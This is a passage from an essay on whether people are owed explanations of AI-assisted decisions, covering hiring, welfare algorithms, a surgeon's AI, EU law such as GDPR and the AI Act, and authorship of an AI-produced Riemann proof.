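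Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that a decision was wrong. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be illegal discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family, and they couldn't tell from a score alone what the employer had inferred from it, or whether the inference was sound.

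Vredenburgh thinks a general description of the rules behind a decision, with the reasons for them, is usually enough, and that people aren't entitled to every detail. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's income for the year and assumed she had earned it evenly. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing. The algorithm would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, and the government might demand the benefits back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong in their own cases.

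The people who sent the debt notices could have found the mistake in the same way. An official who can't state the rule she is applying can't notice that it is a bad rule.

Vredenburgh's argument applies less directly to Martin. The teachers needed protection from an employer whose interests might conflict with theirs, whereas Martin and his surgeon both want him to live. He doesn't need to know the AI's rules so that he can obey them. To improve his chances, he needs to know what makes aneurysms grow, not how the AI works. His surgeon can tell him to stop smoking because smoking makes them grow faster.

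But if the hospital were short of operating theatres, their interests might conflict. An AI that recommended whatever saved the most lives overall might advise Martin to wait because someone else needed the theatre more. Martin would then have a strong claim to know that rule, and the surgeon would mislead him if she mentioned only how well patients did in the trial. She needs to know at least what the AI is trying to achieve.

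Explanations can be expensive, and a simple one may be inaccurate. Vredenburgh suggests that people should have free access to experts who can help them understand a decision. She also thinks that when the stakes are high and a decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to, institutions shouldn't use a system so opaque that nobody can learn how to follow its rules.

Other philosophers doubt that any such general right exists. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it is often unnecessary or impossible to fulfil. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks it may be impossible to extract the explanations people want from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This seems reasonable for the surgeon's AI, because a trial can measure whether patients survive. It would have been little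 help to a teacher who thought the model had made a mistake about her, because a school system can have good results overall and still fire the wrong person.

### When the AI and the person disagree

Baum and colleagues argue that the people making a decision often need an explanation themselves. In their example, a manager named Herbert is choosing someone for a senior job. He reads the applications and puts April, a Black woman, in his top three. The company's AI leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation. Herbert has good but not conclusive reasons for preferring April, and a trustworthy organisation has certified the AI as reliable.

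The AI may have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased against Black women. Herbert can't tell which, so he can't weigh the AI's reasons against his own. Baum and colleagues conclude that whatever he decides will be arbitrary. If he rejects April and the AI was biased, he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her, because he wasn't in a position to know he was doing so. April then has nobody to hold responsible for the discrimination.

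An explanation would help. If the AI had marked April down because of her university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might realise that these facts were proxies for her race. If it had marked her down because she seemed likely to leave, he could ask her about her plans.

But the surgeon's decision needn't be arbitrary. Suppose she is right about whether to operate in 80 cases out of 100, the AI is right in 95, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 19 cases the AI will be right and she will be wrong, and in 4 cases the reverse. So when they disagree, the AI is right 19 times out of 23, about 83 per cent of the time. If she knows this and has no special reason to doubt its advice about Martin, she has a good reason to follow it.

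Baum and colleagues accept in a footnote that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, but they add that the person and the AI may have equally good records, and that in hiring it is often hard to tell who was right. That seems correct, since Herbert's company never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done. So their argument is convincing for Herbert, but much less convincing for a surgeon whose AI has done well in a good trial.

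A good overall record can also hide bad treatment of a small group. If the AI gave poor advice to one patient in fifty because of their race, it could still be right 95 per cent of the time. Researchers can check for this by comparing results for different groups, without explaining any single piece of advice. A surgeon who knows that researchers have made this comparison can better answer for following the AI's advice than one who knows only the overall figure.

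Oddly, if Herbert isn't responsible, companies seem to be rewarded for buying AI systems that give no explanations, since their managers can then say they didn't know. Baum and colleagues suppose that Herbert justifiably trusts the certificate, but in their disagreement case he also knows that such systems can have hidden biases. Someone who drives fast past a school doesn't know that a child will run out, yet he is responsible for taking the risk. If Herbert rejects April without trying to check the AI for bias, we can at least ask him why he took that risk with her career.

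Baum and colleagues don't think every decision needs a responsible person with an explanation. They think that if self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers in some conditions, it might be right to use them even if nobody were responsible for a particular crash.

### Can a hospital understand what its surgeons don't?

Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship and found that the crew divided the work of fixing the ship's position near land. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down, and another drew the lines on a chart. Together they knew where the ship was, although no single sailor did the whole job.

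Perhaps an institution can understand something in a similar way. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) says that a mathematical community can develop and sustain understanding collectively. A hospital might do the same with Martin's case. A radiologist knows which shapes of aneurysm are likely to burst, an anaesthetist knows what the operation does to weak kidneys, and an engineer has tested which measurements make the AI change its advice. Together they might be able to give Martin something like the second answer. His surgeon could then tell him that she can't explain the advice herself but can send him to people who can.

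This would often be good enough, provided that somebody puts the pieces together. If a nurse knows that blood results have been arriving late, and an engineer knows that the AI depends on them, but the two never talk, the hospital has the facts it needs but doesn't understand why the AI's predictions have got worse and can't explain it. Hills's tests suggest checking for understanding by giving the hospital's staff a new case and seeing whether they can work out together what the AI will advise and why.

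Institutions can also lose this ability. Vredenburgh quotes an Indiana state senator, Vi Simpson, on what happened when the state automated its welfare system. People who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could once ring their caseworker to find out which form they had forgotten to sign, but after the change they had nobody to ring.

An institution can't piece together an explanation if none of its members knows any part of it. If no one at the hospital knows why the AI prefers waiting for patients like Martin, the staff can't find out by pooling what they know. They may still understand a great deal about when to trust the AI, and that is probably what the board most needs from them.

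Unlike a single surgeon, a hospital can pay compensation, stop using the AI and warn other hospitals. But if the surgeon says she followed the hospital's policy, and the hospital says it relied on the manufacturer, Martin's family may never get an answer from anyone. The law can partly solve this by making one of them pay, whoever was at fault, which would help the family financially but wouldn't tell them why Martin died.

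### What European law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that the company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case, C-203/22, that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

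The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and how. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the company needn't disclose its algorithm. The court thought a complicated formula wouldn't be a good explanation anyway, and suggested that telling the customer how far the result would have changed with different data might be enough. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), if the explanation would reveal a trade secret, the company must submit it to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

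So a company can't satisfy the GDPR just by saying that its scores are usually accurate. It has to answer something like Grimm's what-if questions, but only about the score, so it doesn't have to explain why people with a certain history fail to pay their phone bills. In this case, the duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which calculated the score, not on the phone company that acted on it.

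Martin might not have this right, because the rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in 2023 the court read this broadly, so that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If the same reasoning applies in medicine, a surgeon who nearly always follows the AI's advice might be drawing strongly on it, while one who weighs that advice against her own examination probably isn't. Oddly, Martin would then have a stronger claim to an explanation if his surgeon relied more on the AI.

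The EU's AI Act adds another right, which also applies when a human makes the final decision. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever used certain high-risk AI systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring systems, so April could ask Herbert's company for an explanation. If Herbert said only that the AI had ranked her below the top three and he had gone along with it, he would have described the AI's role, but hardly the main elements of the decision.

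Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed rules, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general start date didn't change.

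The EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it isn't clear whether April could use Article 86 before December 2027. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless someone significantly changes their design.

Article 86 probably wouldn't help Martin even then. An AI that advises on surgery would normally count as a medical device, and the Act deals with those in a different annex. His surgeon would still have to tell him about the risks and alternatives under ordinary medical law.

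### Who answers for a proof that no author understands?

Mathematicians have started to say what they expect of one another, although nobody has a legal right to an explanation of a theorem. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June with the support of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It holds that when mathematicians publish work done with AI, responsibility for its correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors". They are also responsible for the adequacy of the arguments and for citing earlier work fully and accurately, and they cannot assign credit or responsibility to the AI.

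Levent Alpöge could answer for the correctness of the Riemann proof almost as soon as he released it. He could point to the checkers, as the surgeon pointed to the trial, and anyone who doubted him could run them again.

It was much harder for Alpöge to answer for the citations, because an author who doesn't know which ideas make a proof work can't be sure whose ideas they are. He traced one stage of the argument to Sergei Stepanov, but nobody could have read 17 million lines to see who else deserved credit, and Lean doesn't check attribution. A mathematician who thought Claude had used her method without acknowledgement would need an answer from someone who understood both her work and the proof.

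Scientists already sign papers that none of them fully understands. In 2015, two teams at CERN published a paper with more than 5,000 authors that measured the mass of the Higgs boson. The guidelines that many medical journals follow require each author to agree to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about a paper's accuracy, but they don't require each author to be an expert on everything in it. This is a sensible rule for large teams, because at least one author will know the answer to almost any question. But no author could answer questions about much of the Riemann proof in November.

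Ben Green handled authorship differently with his version of the Landau–Siegel proof. Quanta Magazine reported that he claimed no originality. He therefore gave up credit for the idea, but he still took responsibility for the proof by publishing it. He could do this easily because the proof was short enough for him to understand.

Readers can't always tell whether an author understands their own paper. Hadari and Koberda describe how a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a paper, which he came to suspect an AI had written entirely. The author had disclosed using AI, but too vaguely for him to tell how much of the work was the author's own. A clear explanation used to be good evidence that the author understood the argument, but now an AI may have written the explanation too.

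The Leiden Declaration suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-assisted work. Under a strict version of that rule, a journal would have had to reject the Riemann proof in November, even though mathematicians knew it was correct. People could still have used the theorem, since Alpöge had already released the code, but nobody could have published the proof as an author until someone could answer questions about it.

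Such a rule would also matter if something went wrong. If someone had found in late November that a bug affected all the checkers, a corrected checker could have shown Alpöge which step had failed, and he could have withdrawn the proof and apologised. But he would probably have had to ask Claude whether the argument could be saved.
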